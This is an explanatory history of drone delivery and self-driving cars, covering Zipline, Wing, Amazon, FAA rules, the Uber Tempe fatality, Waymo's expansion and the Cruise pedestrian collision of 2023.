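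Blood is well suited to drone delivery. It is light, urgently needed and hard to stock, because a small hospital cannot predict which blood type its next patient will need and platelets last only about five days. A central store can keep a small stock of each blood type and product for many hospitals if it can deliver quickly.

Marie Paul Nisingizwe of the University of British Columbia led the first large evaluation of Zipline's blood deliveries in Rwanda. It covered 12,733 orders that drones delivered to 20 health facilities between March 2017 and December 2019, about a dozen a day. That was far below capacity, since each of Zipline's two bases there could make up to 500 deliveries a day, according to OHS Career's *Blood drones improve drops*.

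Blood ordered by drone took 49.6 minutes on average to arrive, including the time to prepare the order. *Facilitators and barriers to blood and blood product accessibility and use*, a review of research across sub-Saharan Africa, records that this was 79 minutes faster than the blood centres' estimates of the drive and 98 minutes faster than estimates from Google Maps. The time saved ranged from 3 to 211 minutes, depending on the distance and the road. Nobody timed vans and drones side by side, but modest errors in the estimates could not explain the average gap.

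Nisingizwe's team also found that about seven fewer units of blood expired unused each month after the drones arrived, a fall of 67 per cent after a year. The study compared the trends before and after the launch, so its estimate of the drones' effect would include any other improvement in how hospitals managed blood at the time.

*Last-Mile Delivery in Healthcare*, a later study by Harriet Jeon, Claudio Lucarelli, Hummy Song and colleagues, dealt with that problem by comparing hospitals that Zipline reached at different times. It set the change at each hospital when drones arrived against the change over the same period at hospitals without the service, which removes trends common to the whole country. Hospitals served by drones cut their stocks of red blood cells and threw less away. Penn Today reports that stocks fell by 63 per cent, deaths in hospital from bleeding after childbirth by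 51 per cent, and deaths among trauma patients by 30 per cent.

Deaths fell mainly in hospitals near the drone bases. Those hospitals also gave more transfusions, especially of platelets and frozen plasma, which they could not keep in stock. This is what one would expect if fast delivery saved lives, and it makes coincidence less likely. A 2026 review, *Mapping the research landscape of UAV- and eVTOL-enabled emergency medical services*, treated the 51 per cent figure as unconfirmed because it had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. A journal has since accepted the study, but the independent confirmation that the review called for is still needed. The evidence that drones sped up delivery and reduced waste is stronger than the evidence for a particular number of lives saved.

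### Wing in Australia and Amazon in Britain

Wing started in 2012 as a project in Google's research laboratory and made its first test deliveries to farmers in Queensland, Australia, in 2014. In 2018 it ran a trial in Bonython, a suburb of Canberra, where some residents complained about the noise, and Wing then designed quieter propellers. In April 2019 Australia's aviation regulator let it open a commercial service in suburbs on the other side of the city, and that September Wing began flying in Logan, near Brisbane. Its customers ordered coffee, snacks and medicines weighing up to about a kilogram. The company counted about 100,000 deliveries by August 2021 and more than 200,000 by March 2022, most of them in Australia.

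Amazon tested delivery drones abroad partly because it was impatient with American regulators. In March 2015 its policy chief, Paul Misener, told a Senate committee that the FAA had taken so long to approve one test drone that Amazon had already abandoned the design. In July 2016 the British government agreed to let Amazon test flights beyond the pilot's sight and with one person overseeing several drones. On 7 December that year a drone delivered a TV streaming stick and a bag of popcorn to a customer near Cambridge, 13 minutes after the order. The trial began with two customers and never became a public service. Amazon cut much of its British drone staff in 2021.

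### How American approval worked

In February 2012 Congress told the FAA to bring drones safely into the national airspace by the end of September 2015. Bezos took his earliest date from that deadline. It was the first time Congress had given the agency that job, according to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*. The FAA missed the deadline and at first let companies fly only by individual exemption. Under this system the start-up Flirtey made the first FAA-approved delivery in the United States in July 2015, taking medical supplies to a clinic in rural Virginia.

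From August 2016, the FAA's Part 107 rule allowed companies to fly drones weighing less than 55 pounds, parcel included, below 400 feet, by day and within the pilot's sight. Companies could carry goods for money under those conditions if the flight stayed within one state. The FAA could waive many of the limits, including the requirement to keep the drone in sight, but the rule barred it from waiving that requirement for companies carrying other people's goods for hire.

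The FAA (2023) told Congress that a company could make paid drone deliveries beyond visual line of sight only by operating as an air carrier under Part 135, the rules for charter operators and air taxis. The agency worked out how to apply those rules to drones during a pilot programme from 2017 to 2020, in which state, local and tribal governments teamed up with companies.

Companies had to clear several hurdles under Part 135:

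- The company obtained an air carrier certificate in a five-phase process that examined its manuals, training and staff. The smallest certificate covered a single pilot, and a standard one had no fixed limit on size.
- The FAA approved the aircraft, either with a type certificate, as for an ordinary aeroplane, or with an exemption from needing one.
- The company got exemptions from rules that assume a crew on board, such as the duty to carry the flight manual in the aircraft.
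- It got a waiver or exemption from the rule that pilots must see and avoid other aircraft, and had to show what would do the job instead.
- The FAA reviewed the effects on noise, wildlife and historic sites.
- The FAA then wrote the delivery area into the company's operations specifications, the document that defines what an airline may do and where.

Wing received the first single-pilot certificate in April 2019. UPS received the first standard one that September, and made its first delivery under it on 27 September at a hospital campus in Raleigh, North Carolina. The FAA (2019) presented the UPS certificate as a product of the pilot programme. Supply Chain Dive reported that Amazon had applied before UPS but that the agency asked it for more information. Amazon did not get its certificate until August 2020. Zipline followed in June 2022, and Causey Aviation, which flies for the Israeli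 company Flytrex, in January 2023.

According to the FAA's 2026 assessment, a Part 135 operator such as UPS has had to amend its operations specifications for every new delivery area. Each amendment needed an environmental review, which typically took six to eight months and sometimes a year. Between November 2021 and July 2025 the FAA completed more than twenty of these reviews for individual companies, and every one found no significant impact. Aviation Today (2019) had reported that UPS's certificate allowed it to expand to new places without further FAA approval unless it changed the aircraft or the kind of use. UPS was more cautious than the press, telling Insurance Journal (2019) that home deliveries were years away.

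### Why there were so few deliveries

By September 2023, Walmart's drone partners had made a little over 10,000 deliveries in seven states, according to The Verge Today. That total was about 0.02 percent of the roughly 60 million parcels Americans receive in a single day.

The biggest obstacle was the rule about seeing other aircraft. Since drones had no approved way of detecting them, companies posted observers along the route to watch the sky and warn the pilot by radio. If one observer can watch a circle a mile in radius, covering the ten-mile radius that Bezos described takes at least a hundred observers. A company could use fewer by flying one fixed route, but it could then deliver only to homes near that route, and it still needed several people to replace one van driver.

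Getting an aircraft approved was also slow. Matternet, whose drones UPS flew, needed about four years to obtain the first type certificate for a delivery drone, in September 2022. Other companies relied on exemptions, which came with conditions. Amazon's drone was the hardest to approve because it was so heavy. It weighed nineteen times as much as its largest parcel, while Wing's weighed six times as much as its own, and at cruising speed it had nearly seven times the kinetic energy of Wing's. The FAA initially barred it from flying over people or busy roads, which made many homes in ordinary suburbs hard to reach.

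Bezos had said the hard part was making sure a drone could not land on somebody's head, and Amazon's tests showed he was right. In June 2021, a motor failed on a drone switching from climbing to forward flight at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. The drone fell about 160 feet and started a fire that burned some 25 acres. Bloomberg later counted five crashes there in four months. Smaller drones also failed, but did less damage. In September 2022, a Wing drone came down on a power line in Logan and cut off electricity to about 2,000 customers.

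People disputed both how loud the drones were and how to measure their noise. The FAA averages noise over 24 hours, adding ten decibels to night flights. It considers the impact significant if flights raise the average by at least 1.5 decibels, to 65 or higher. A few loud seconds hardly change a 24-hour average. The FAA estimates that five deliveries a day produce an average of 55.8 decibels at 33 feet, well below the threshold. But people hear each flight, and a drone's high whine is hard to ignore. The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* says that noise below the threshold can still affect people and asks companies to respond to complaints.

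In December 2022, Amazon began drone deliveries in two towns, including College Station, Texas. When it asked to raise its limit there from about 200 flights a day to 469, residents compared the drones to flying chainsaws, and in July 2024 the mayor wrote to the FAA to object. Amazon said it would look for another site.

Demand had been low even before that. By May 2023 Amazon had completed only about 100 deliveries, against a target of 10,000 for the year, and had laid off part of the drone team. In 2024 it closed its other site, in Lockeford, California, and in November it opened one near Phoenix with a quieter drone, the MK30, which could fly in light rain. In December two MK30s crashed at Pendleton on the same day. Rain had caused errors in the lidar that measured their height, so the software treated the drones as landed and cut the motors in mid-air.

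### Flying without observers

The alternative to observers was to detect other aircraft with instruments. Aircraft flying near the busiest American airports must broadcast their position by radio, so a drone company there can track most of them with a cheap receiver. Elsewhere, many small aircraft transmit nothing, and the company needs radar, cameras or microphones to find them. The FAA told Congress in May 2023 that no single method was good enough and that operators had to combine several.

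That summer the FAA began to accept such combinations. Flying's *Zipline Drone Delivery Secures Latest BVLOS Approval in Wave of FAA Exemptions* describes permissions given in August and September 2023 to four companies: Phoenix Air Unmanned, which inspects power lines; the avionics maker uAvionix; UPS; and Zipline. Zipline's drones carried microphones to detect approaching aircraft by sound. Zipline stood to gain more than most because it already had a certificate for the longest commercial drone deliveries in the country, up to 26 miles round trip from its base in Kannapolis, North Carolina, according to FreightWaves' *FAA certification puts drone firm Zipline in league of its own*.

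Wing received a similar permission in December 2023, and Amazon in May 2024, after showing FAA inspectors that its drone could detect and avoid aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon. In July 2024 the FAA let Wing and Zipline fly in the same airspace around Dallas without observers, with their software exchanging flight plans to keep the drones apart. Each company still needed its own permission, and the FAA did not propose a general rule, Part 108, until August 2025.

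## The Tempe crash and the missed deadlines, 2018 to 2022

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents. Uber gave the agency the car's recordings.

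The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a roof lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It drove itself only on routes that Uber had mapped, at up to 45 miles an hour, by day or night, with a safety driver in the seat. That evening it was on its second lap of an 11-mile loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The road was dry and had street lights.

### How the software lost track of her

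The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Tests at the site showed that the car could stop from its speed of 44 miles an hour in 2.1 seconds. The sensors tracked her until the impact and reported no faults, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
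|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Clear of the car |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

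The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and treated Herzberg as a new object. An unknown object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. It therefore predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane, although her successive positions showed that she was walking across the road.

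Even if the software had correctly classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted right away that she would cross the road. Uber had not included crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so the software could predict it only from a person's movement, and only if it classified them continuously as a pedestrian. The software planned to steer around her to the right 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact she had walked too far for that to work.

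### Why the car did not brake

At that point the software computed that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency. An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the acceleration due to gravity, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. Uber worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when the pause began.

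After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

A rough calculation shows the effect of this rule. With 1.2 seconds to go, the car had some 22 metres left. Stopping from 43 miles an hour within Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres, so the car could not have stopped in time under that limit. But if the brakes had reached that force at once, the car would have hit her at about 18 miles an hour, a speed at which most pedestrians survive. The actual speed would have been higher, because brakes take a moment to build up force and Uber limited how quickly they could do so.

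The Volvo had its own emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system working, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, sent a standard XC90 towards a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either missed it or slowed a great deal.

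### The safety driver and the company

Uber's design left emergencies to the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about a second before, and began to steer two hundredths of a second before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

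The report treats the safety driver's behaviour as both an individual failure and a predictable one. Studies in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring have found that people stop paying attention to automatic systems that rarely fail, and that the rarer the failures are, the worse people are at detecting them. The driver had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control, covering about 800 miles. "Automation performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem," wrote Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman.

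Uber had made the safety driver's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017 it put two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person, with a simpler tablet for the notes, so that it could run more cars. A camera recorded every safety driver, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video. In the reviews they did between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 people breaking the ban on phones. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

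The board voted 3-0 that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment and staff supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on Uber's role. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes him calling the failures of machine and driver "symptoms of a deeper problem" in the company. His view seems right, since Uber chose to use a lone driver, leave the video unwatched, adopt the braking rule and disable the brake.

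t is hard to disagree, since the lone driver, the unwatched video, the braking rule and the disabled brake were all Uber's choices.

### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped its road tests in every city the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there eight days after the crash. Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon afterwards (FreightWaves, *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*). Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

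Uber went back on the road in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles an hour. Each car again carried two people, and a camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber kept Volvo's emergency brake on, dropped the one-second pause, and made the software remember an object's past positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds ahead and braked in time. This showed that Uber had fixed this failure, but not that the software could handle failures the company had not yet met.

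Toyota and Nvidia also paused their road tests for a time. Pennsylvania issued testing guidance in July 2018 that drew on the crash. The state asked companies testing at speeds above 25 miles an hour to put a second person in the car or give a lone driver extra training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there did so. Arizona made no changes, and when the NTSB reported in November 2019, any other company could still test there as Uber had.

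The NTSB asked federal regulators to require safety plans from developers and to evaluate those plans. Only 16 companies had submitted them voluntarily, while 62 held permits to test in California. Regulators did not make the plans compulsory in this period.

### Why rare situations add up

Uber's repair covered one kind of failure, and a car without a safety driver has to cope with almost all of them. A simplified illustration, with invented numbers, shows why that takes so long. Suppose that traffic contains a million kinds of situation, and that the frequency of each is proportional to 1/rank: the second commonest occurs half as often as the commonest, the third a third as often, and so on. The share of occurrences that a car can handle, if it has mastered the n commonest kinds, is

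(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

The lower sum is about 14.4.

| Kinds of situation mastered | Share of occurrences handled |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of kinds adds about 16 percentage points. A team that has gone from 52 to 84 per cent has mastered another 99,000 kinds and still has 900,000 to go, though it may feel close to the end. The remaining kinds are also hard to find. The 100,000th most common kind turns up about once in 1.4 million occurrences, so a test fleet has to drive a very long way to see it once.

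A good demonstration is therefore weak evidence of readiness. A car that handles 84 per cent of situations has a 42 per cent chance of getting through a drive with five of them. If its makers try the drive five times, they have a 93 per cent chance of at least one perfect run to show the press. Choosing an easy route and a dry day raises that chance further. In service, the same car would meet fifty such situations a day and fail in eight of them on average.

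The illustration depends heavily on its assumptions. Nobody had counted the kinds of situation on the road or measured how fast their frequency falls. With a billion kinds instead of a million, mastering 1,000 would cover only 35 per cent of occurrences. If frequency fell with the square of the rank, the same 1,000 would cover more than 99.9 per cent, and the problem would nearly disappear. A car also doesn't have to master each kind separately. If it stops for any solid object in its lane, it can deal with thousands of kinds without recognising any of them. A car that doesn't understand a situation usually blocks the road rather than killing someone.

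The Tempe crash was a poor example of the rare-event problem, because Uber had failed to prepare its software for something common. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and the company used motorised dummies to train the drivers for this.

### The companies lower their promises

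Restricting where and when a car drives shortens the list of situations it must handle, and executives began to talk about doing that instead of building cars that could go anywhere. Steven Shladover, who had doubted the dates in 2016, puts the change in 2018. In Scientific American's *'Self-Driving' Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, he writes that the heads of Waymo, GM, Ford and Aurora, a start-up that Chris Urmson co-founded after leaving Google, started to say that self-driving would arrive gradually, in restricted places. *Driverless Cars Stall*, a review of 2019, reports that Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that self-driving cars would probably never drive in all conditions. In April 2019 Jim Hackett, then Ford's chief executive, admitted that the industry had overestimated how soon the cars would arrive.

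GM's Cruise postponed the taxi service it had planned for 2019. Elon Musk kept promising full autonomy for Teslas but pushed back the date. *Still Waiting for Self-Driving Cars*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that he predicted it by the end of 2021, after similar predictions in 2017, 2019 and 2020.

Companies then began to leave the field. In December 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, invested $400 million in the company and ended up with 26 per cent of it. Lyft sold its unit to Toyota in 2021, the year by which its co-founder John Zimmer had expected self-driving cars to provide most of its rides. In 2022, according to The Conversation, Zimmer said the technology would not replace drivers for at least a decade.

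In the largest closure, Ford announced on 26 October 2022 that it was shutting down Argo AI, which it had backed since 2017. Ford and Volkswagen each held about 39 per cent of the company, according to *Ford reports net loss on decision to shift spending from Argo AI*. AP's *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss* (2022) reported that Ford took a $2.7 billion charge. People familiar with the matter told Fortune (2022) that Volkswagen withdrew because Ford had.

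Other companies turned from passengers to freight. Shladover thought motorways offered simpler traffic than the dense cities where taxis earn the most, and that a truck could drive very cautiously without annoying anyone on board. Aurora planned to start a driverless trucking business in 2023 and a taxi business in 2024, but its first driverless trucks didn't go into service until 2025.

### Technology, supervision or money

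Engineers mostly blamed the delay on the difficulty of driving. Shladover's main explanation was that software struggled to perceive a street, anticipate what others would do and respond to hazards. Gustav Markkula of the University of Leeds told Communications of the ACM that the software lacked the implicit understanding of human behaviour that drivers use to deal with one another. The best evidence for this view is that companies with different sensors, budgets and managers all missed their dates, and that those still developing the technology shrank their operating areas. But by 2020 Waymo was carrying passengers in suburbs of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat, which suggests that the obstacle was extending a working system to harder places.

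The NTSB's findings point to human supervision as a weakness in road testing. A company that wants to improve its software on real roads needs people to catch the mistakes, and they get worse at it as the software gets better. Tempe is strong evidence that this is dangerous, and the board had already found inattention and overreliance among the causes of two crashes of Teslas on Autopilot. The crash is weaker evidence about the missed deadlines, because Waymo tested with safety drivers for years without a death, so a careful company could manage the danger with more staff and closer monitoring. The supervision problem does help to explain why carmakers could not simply improve a driver aid until it needed no driver, since drivers are least likely to be watching when the system has almost reached that point.

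Ford's explanation was financial. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that the industry had invested an estimated $100 billion and that "no one has a profitable business model at scale", according to CUNY's Covering Companies' *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric vehicle goals* (2022). He gave no source for the estimate. On the same earnings call he said that Ford still believed in Level 4 but saw "a very long road" ahead, according to AllMind AI's *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call*. Lidar was expensive and scarce enough that some companies made their own or used fewer units, and Shladover expected the sensors and computers to stay expensive for the foreseeable future. Borrowing also became much more expensive in 2022, when American interest rates rose from near zero to more than 3 per cent, which most hurts projects that will not earn anything for years.

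Argo closed even though its cars could drive themselves. Five months earlier, it had begun running them in Miami and Austin with nobody at the wheel. Money was short partly because the technology was developing slowly, and investors would have paid for expensive sensors if the cars had been ready to carry paying passengers in many cities. Because driving was so difficult to automate, Argo still had no self-supporting business after five years, and the cost of capital led Ford to stop in 2022 rather than a few years later.

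Ford moved the money to driver aids, which it could sell at once. Just Auto's *Argo AI wind down costs Ford in Q3* reports that Ford planned to hire Argo's engineers to work on Level 3 and advanced versions of Level 2. Level 2 still depends on human supervision, and the NTSB had called people "very poor" at that task.

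## The first taxis without drivers, 2017 to 2024

While its rivals were missing their target dates, Waymo was already running cars with nobody in the driver's seat. It began on 19 October 2017 in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, five months before Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in neighboring Tempe. An employee rode in the back seat, according to *Waymo rolls out autonomous vans without human drivers* (Krisher, 2017). *Waymo Enters New Phase of Fully Self-Driving Testing* (In Business Phoenix, 2017) put the distance Waymo had driven by then at 3.5 million miles.

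Waymo also missed its target date for offering driverless rides to the public. It had been carrying volunteers around Phoenix since April 2017 with a monitor in the driver's seat, and that November Consumer Reports' *Waymo Rolls Out Driverless Vans in Arizona* reported that members of the public were expected to get driverless rides within a few months. In December 2018 Waymo opened a paid service, Waymo One, but kept safety drivers in the cars. It gave driverless rides to a small group of customers in 2019 and opened them to everyone in October 2020, nearly three years after the announcement. No other company was then offering driverless rides to the public.

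### Why it started in the suburbs

According to CDRinfo, Arizona had no restrictions on self-driving cars in 2017, while some other states required a person in the driver's seat. California, Waymo's home state, did not accept applications for driverless tests until April 2018.

Chandler's streets are wide, well marked and mostly laid out in a grid. It seldom rains there and few people walk, so the cars faced fewer kinds of problems. Because nobody was there to take the wheel if a part failed, Waymo's minivans carried backup steering, braking, computing and power systems that could bring the car to a safe stop.

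But such suburbs were a weak market for taxis because most households there own cars. Taxis earn the most in dense cities, so Waymo had to learn to drive in a place like San Francisco.

### How Waymo opens a new area

Company staff first drive the streets manually to map them in detail. The cars then drive themselves with safety drivers on board, while engineers look for places where the software hesitates or makes mistakes. When the software seems ready, employees ride without a driver, followed by invited members of the public and finally anyone with the app. At each step the company accepts more risk to learn how the cars perform with more people and in more places.

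In San Francisco this took almost three years. Waymo began carrying selected residents in cars with safety drivers in August 2021, and employees in cars without drivers in March 2022. That November, according to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state let it give the public free driverless rides throughout the city and in parts of several towns to the south, at any hour and on roads with speed limits up to 65 miles an hour. Waymo started charging for driverless rides in August 2023 and dropped its waiting list in June 2024. It did not open freeways to riders until late 2025, and a California order halted driverless freeway driving there in November 2026.

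Waymo relies on simulation to test new software. By its own count, it had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation by the spring of 2020. Engineers take a recorded drive, put the new software in control and change the details, so that a pedestrian steps out half a second earlier or an oncoming car goes faster. They can turn a situation that the fleet met once into thousands of variations, which helps with the rare-event problem. But they can only vary situations that the cars have recorded or somebody has imagined.

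Replay also becomes unrealistic when the simulated car does something the real one did not. If it brakes earlier, the recorded car behind will keep to its old path and drive into it. The simulator therefore needs a model of how people drive, so that other road users react. The car needs the same kind of model to predict what the people around it will do.

### From written rules to learned driving

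Junior, Stanford's 2007 robot car, chose among possible paths using a scoring formula that engineers had written. This works until the rules conflict, as when a car must cross the centre line to pass a delivery van. The alternative is to train a neural network on recordings of human drivers to learn which path a person would choose.

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes an early attempt by Waymo's researchers to train a neural network to drive by imitating people. The network's input came from other software that detected road users, not from raw camera pictures, and a separate controller followed the path the network produced. Even with this help, the researchers found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough for complex situations.

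Copying human drivers fails because small errors build up. Suppose the network has probability ε of making a mistake at each step of a drive of T steps. If the car recovers immediately each time, the expected number of bad steps is εT. But human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. In the worst case, the car never recovers, so a mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, and the expected number of bad steps is about εT²/2. At ten steps a second, a ten-minute drive has 6,000 steps, so the worst case has about 3,000 times as many bad steps.

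Bansal and his co-authors dealt with this by altering the recorded drives to put the car out of position, which gave the network practice at recovering. They also added penalties for undesirable events such as collisions. The resulting network handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car.

The next step was to let the software learn from its own attempts. In reinforcement learning, it drives in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself towards actions that score better. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combined this with copying human drivers, using recordings of more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Copying alone did well in easy situations that the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest situations, adding reinforcement learning cut failures by more than 38 per cent, though this was measured in test scenarios, not in a fleet carrying passengers.

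By 2025 Waymo was training a single network to predict other road users' movements and plan the car's own. The network is a transformer, the design behind language models, and it generates movements one step at a time, much as a language model generates text one word at a time. Waymo trained such models on about 500,000 hours of driving for *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is about 10 million miles, roughly a hundred times the 2022 data.

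Waymo found that performance improved as a power law of the computing used in training. The error equals a × C^(−b), where C is the amount of computing and a and b are constants, so each doubling of C cuts the error by the same proportion. If b were 0.1, for example, a doubling would cut the error by 7 per cent, and halving the error would take about a thousand times as much computing. Progress is therefore predictable, but each further improvement takes more computing. Waymo also found that the model should grow one and a half times as fast as the data, and that a small model could rival a larger one if engineers ran it many times and grouped similar results.

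This let Waymo improve its software without engineers having to anticipate each situation. But average performance on recorded driving is little evidence of how the software handles events too rare to affect the average. Engineers also can't see why a network made a decision the way they can read a written rule, so a company needs even more testing to show that the network is safe. Waymo has not published the complete software that runs its taxis, and these papers are better evidence of the direction of its research than of what any particular car was using.

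### California's two permits

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it, according to the CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19150*. Each CPUC permit requires the matching DMV permit. The CPUC created pilot permits in 2018, which don't let companies charge fares, and added deployment permits in November 2020, which do, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

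| CPUC permit | Fares | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment with a safety driver | Yes | February 2022 | February 2022 |
| Pilot without a driver | No | June 2021 | November 2022 |
| Deployment without a driver | Yes | June 2022, in part of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | August 2023 |

Cruise, which GM owned, applied in November 2021 to charge for driverless rides, thirteen months before Waymo did, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. By the summer of 2023 both companies wanted to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour.

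To qualify, Waymo had to show that a representative car had operated on California roads for at least 30 days under its DMV permit. It also had to submit a passenger safety plan, including how riders would find the right car and reach staff, and what would happen if someone threatened a rider.

San Francisco officials, who had documented robotaxis blocking traffic, objected. They wanted the CPUC to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, let fleets grow only in steps, and require public data on unplanned stops. They acknowledged that most of the incidents did not involve Waymo, but said they couldn't tell whether Waymo drove better or only drove less. Waymo replied that the DMV was responsible for deciding where and when its cars could drive. CPUC staff ruled that the city's objections were about policy and were not grounds for a formal protest. Thirty-eight groups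 and politicians wrote in support of Waymo, including the American Council of the Blind and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023).

On 10 August 2023, the commissioners voted 3 to 1 to let Waymo and Cruise collect fares (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023). Commissioner John Reynolds, a former lawyer for Cruise, voted in favour. He said in the CPUC's announcement (2023) that the commission did "not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers, but that he believed they could make roads safer. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, and other city bodies asked for a rehearing because the CPUC had set no limits on area, hours or fleet size and did not require Waymo to report blocked streets.

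A week after the vote, a Cruise robotaxi with a passenger aboard collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver crossed Market Street in San Francisco side by side on a green light. A woman was walking across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. This account comes from an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired. Cruise (2024) published the analysis with a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

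The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. Its software had tracked her and the Nissan accurately until they collided, but did not predict that either would enter the car's lane. The car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 miles an hour in the meantime. It braked only a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its left front wheel ran over her.

Exponent thought that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. But by Exponent's own figures, the car was about 24 metres from the point where it would hit her when the Nissan struck her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car doing 18 miles an hour stops in about 5 metres. If the Cruise car had braked that hard one second after the Nissan's impact, it would have stopped about 10 metres short of that point. Whether it should have avoided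 her depends on whether one expects a driver to brake after seeing somebody hit in the next lane.

Cruise was clearly responsible for what happened next. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove another 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles an hour, with the woman underneath. Cruise's software made an emergency stop after a frontal collision but pulled over to the edge of the road after a side collision. To find the point of impact, it used the last position at which its lidar had tracked the object. The woman lay so low that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out to one side, so the software recorded a side collision.

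The car was already in the outermost lane, and the software should have let it stay there, but did not because a lane edge was mislabelled on the map. The car stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. According to the review, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, told colleagues it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet, because it could otherwise have gone on for up to 100.

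Vogt called the accident extremely rare. The sequence was unusual, but the missing precaution was simple. After hitting anything that may be a person, a car should stay still until somebody has looked underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Pulling over had a purpose, because a car that stops after every bump blocks the street, and blocked streets were San Francisco's main complaint about robotaxis. Cruise recalled all 950 of its driving systems in November to change the software.

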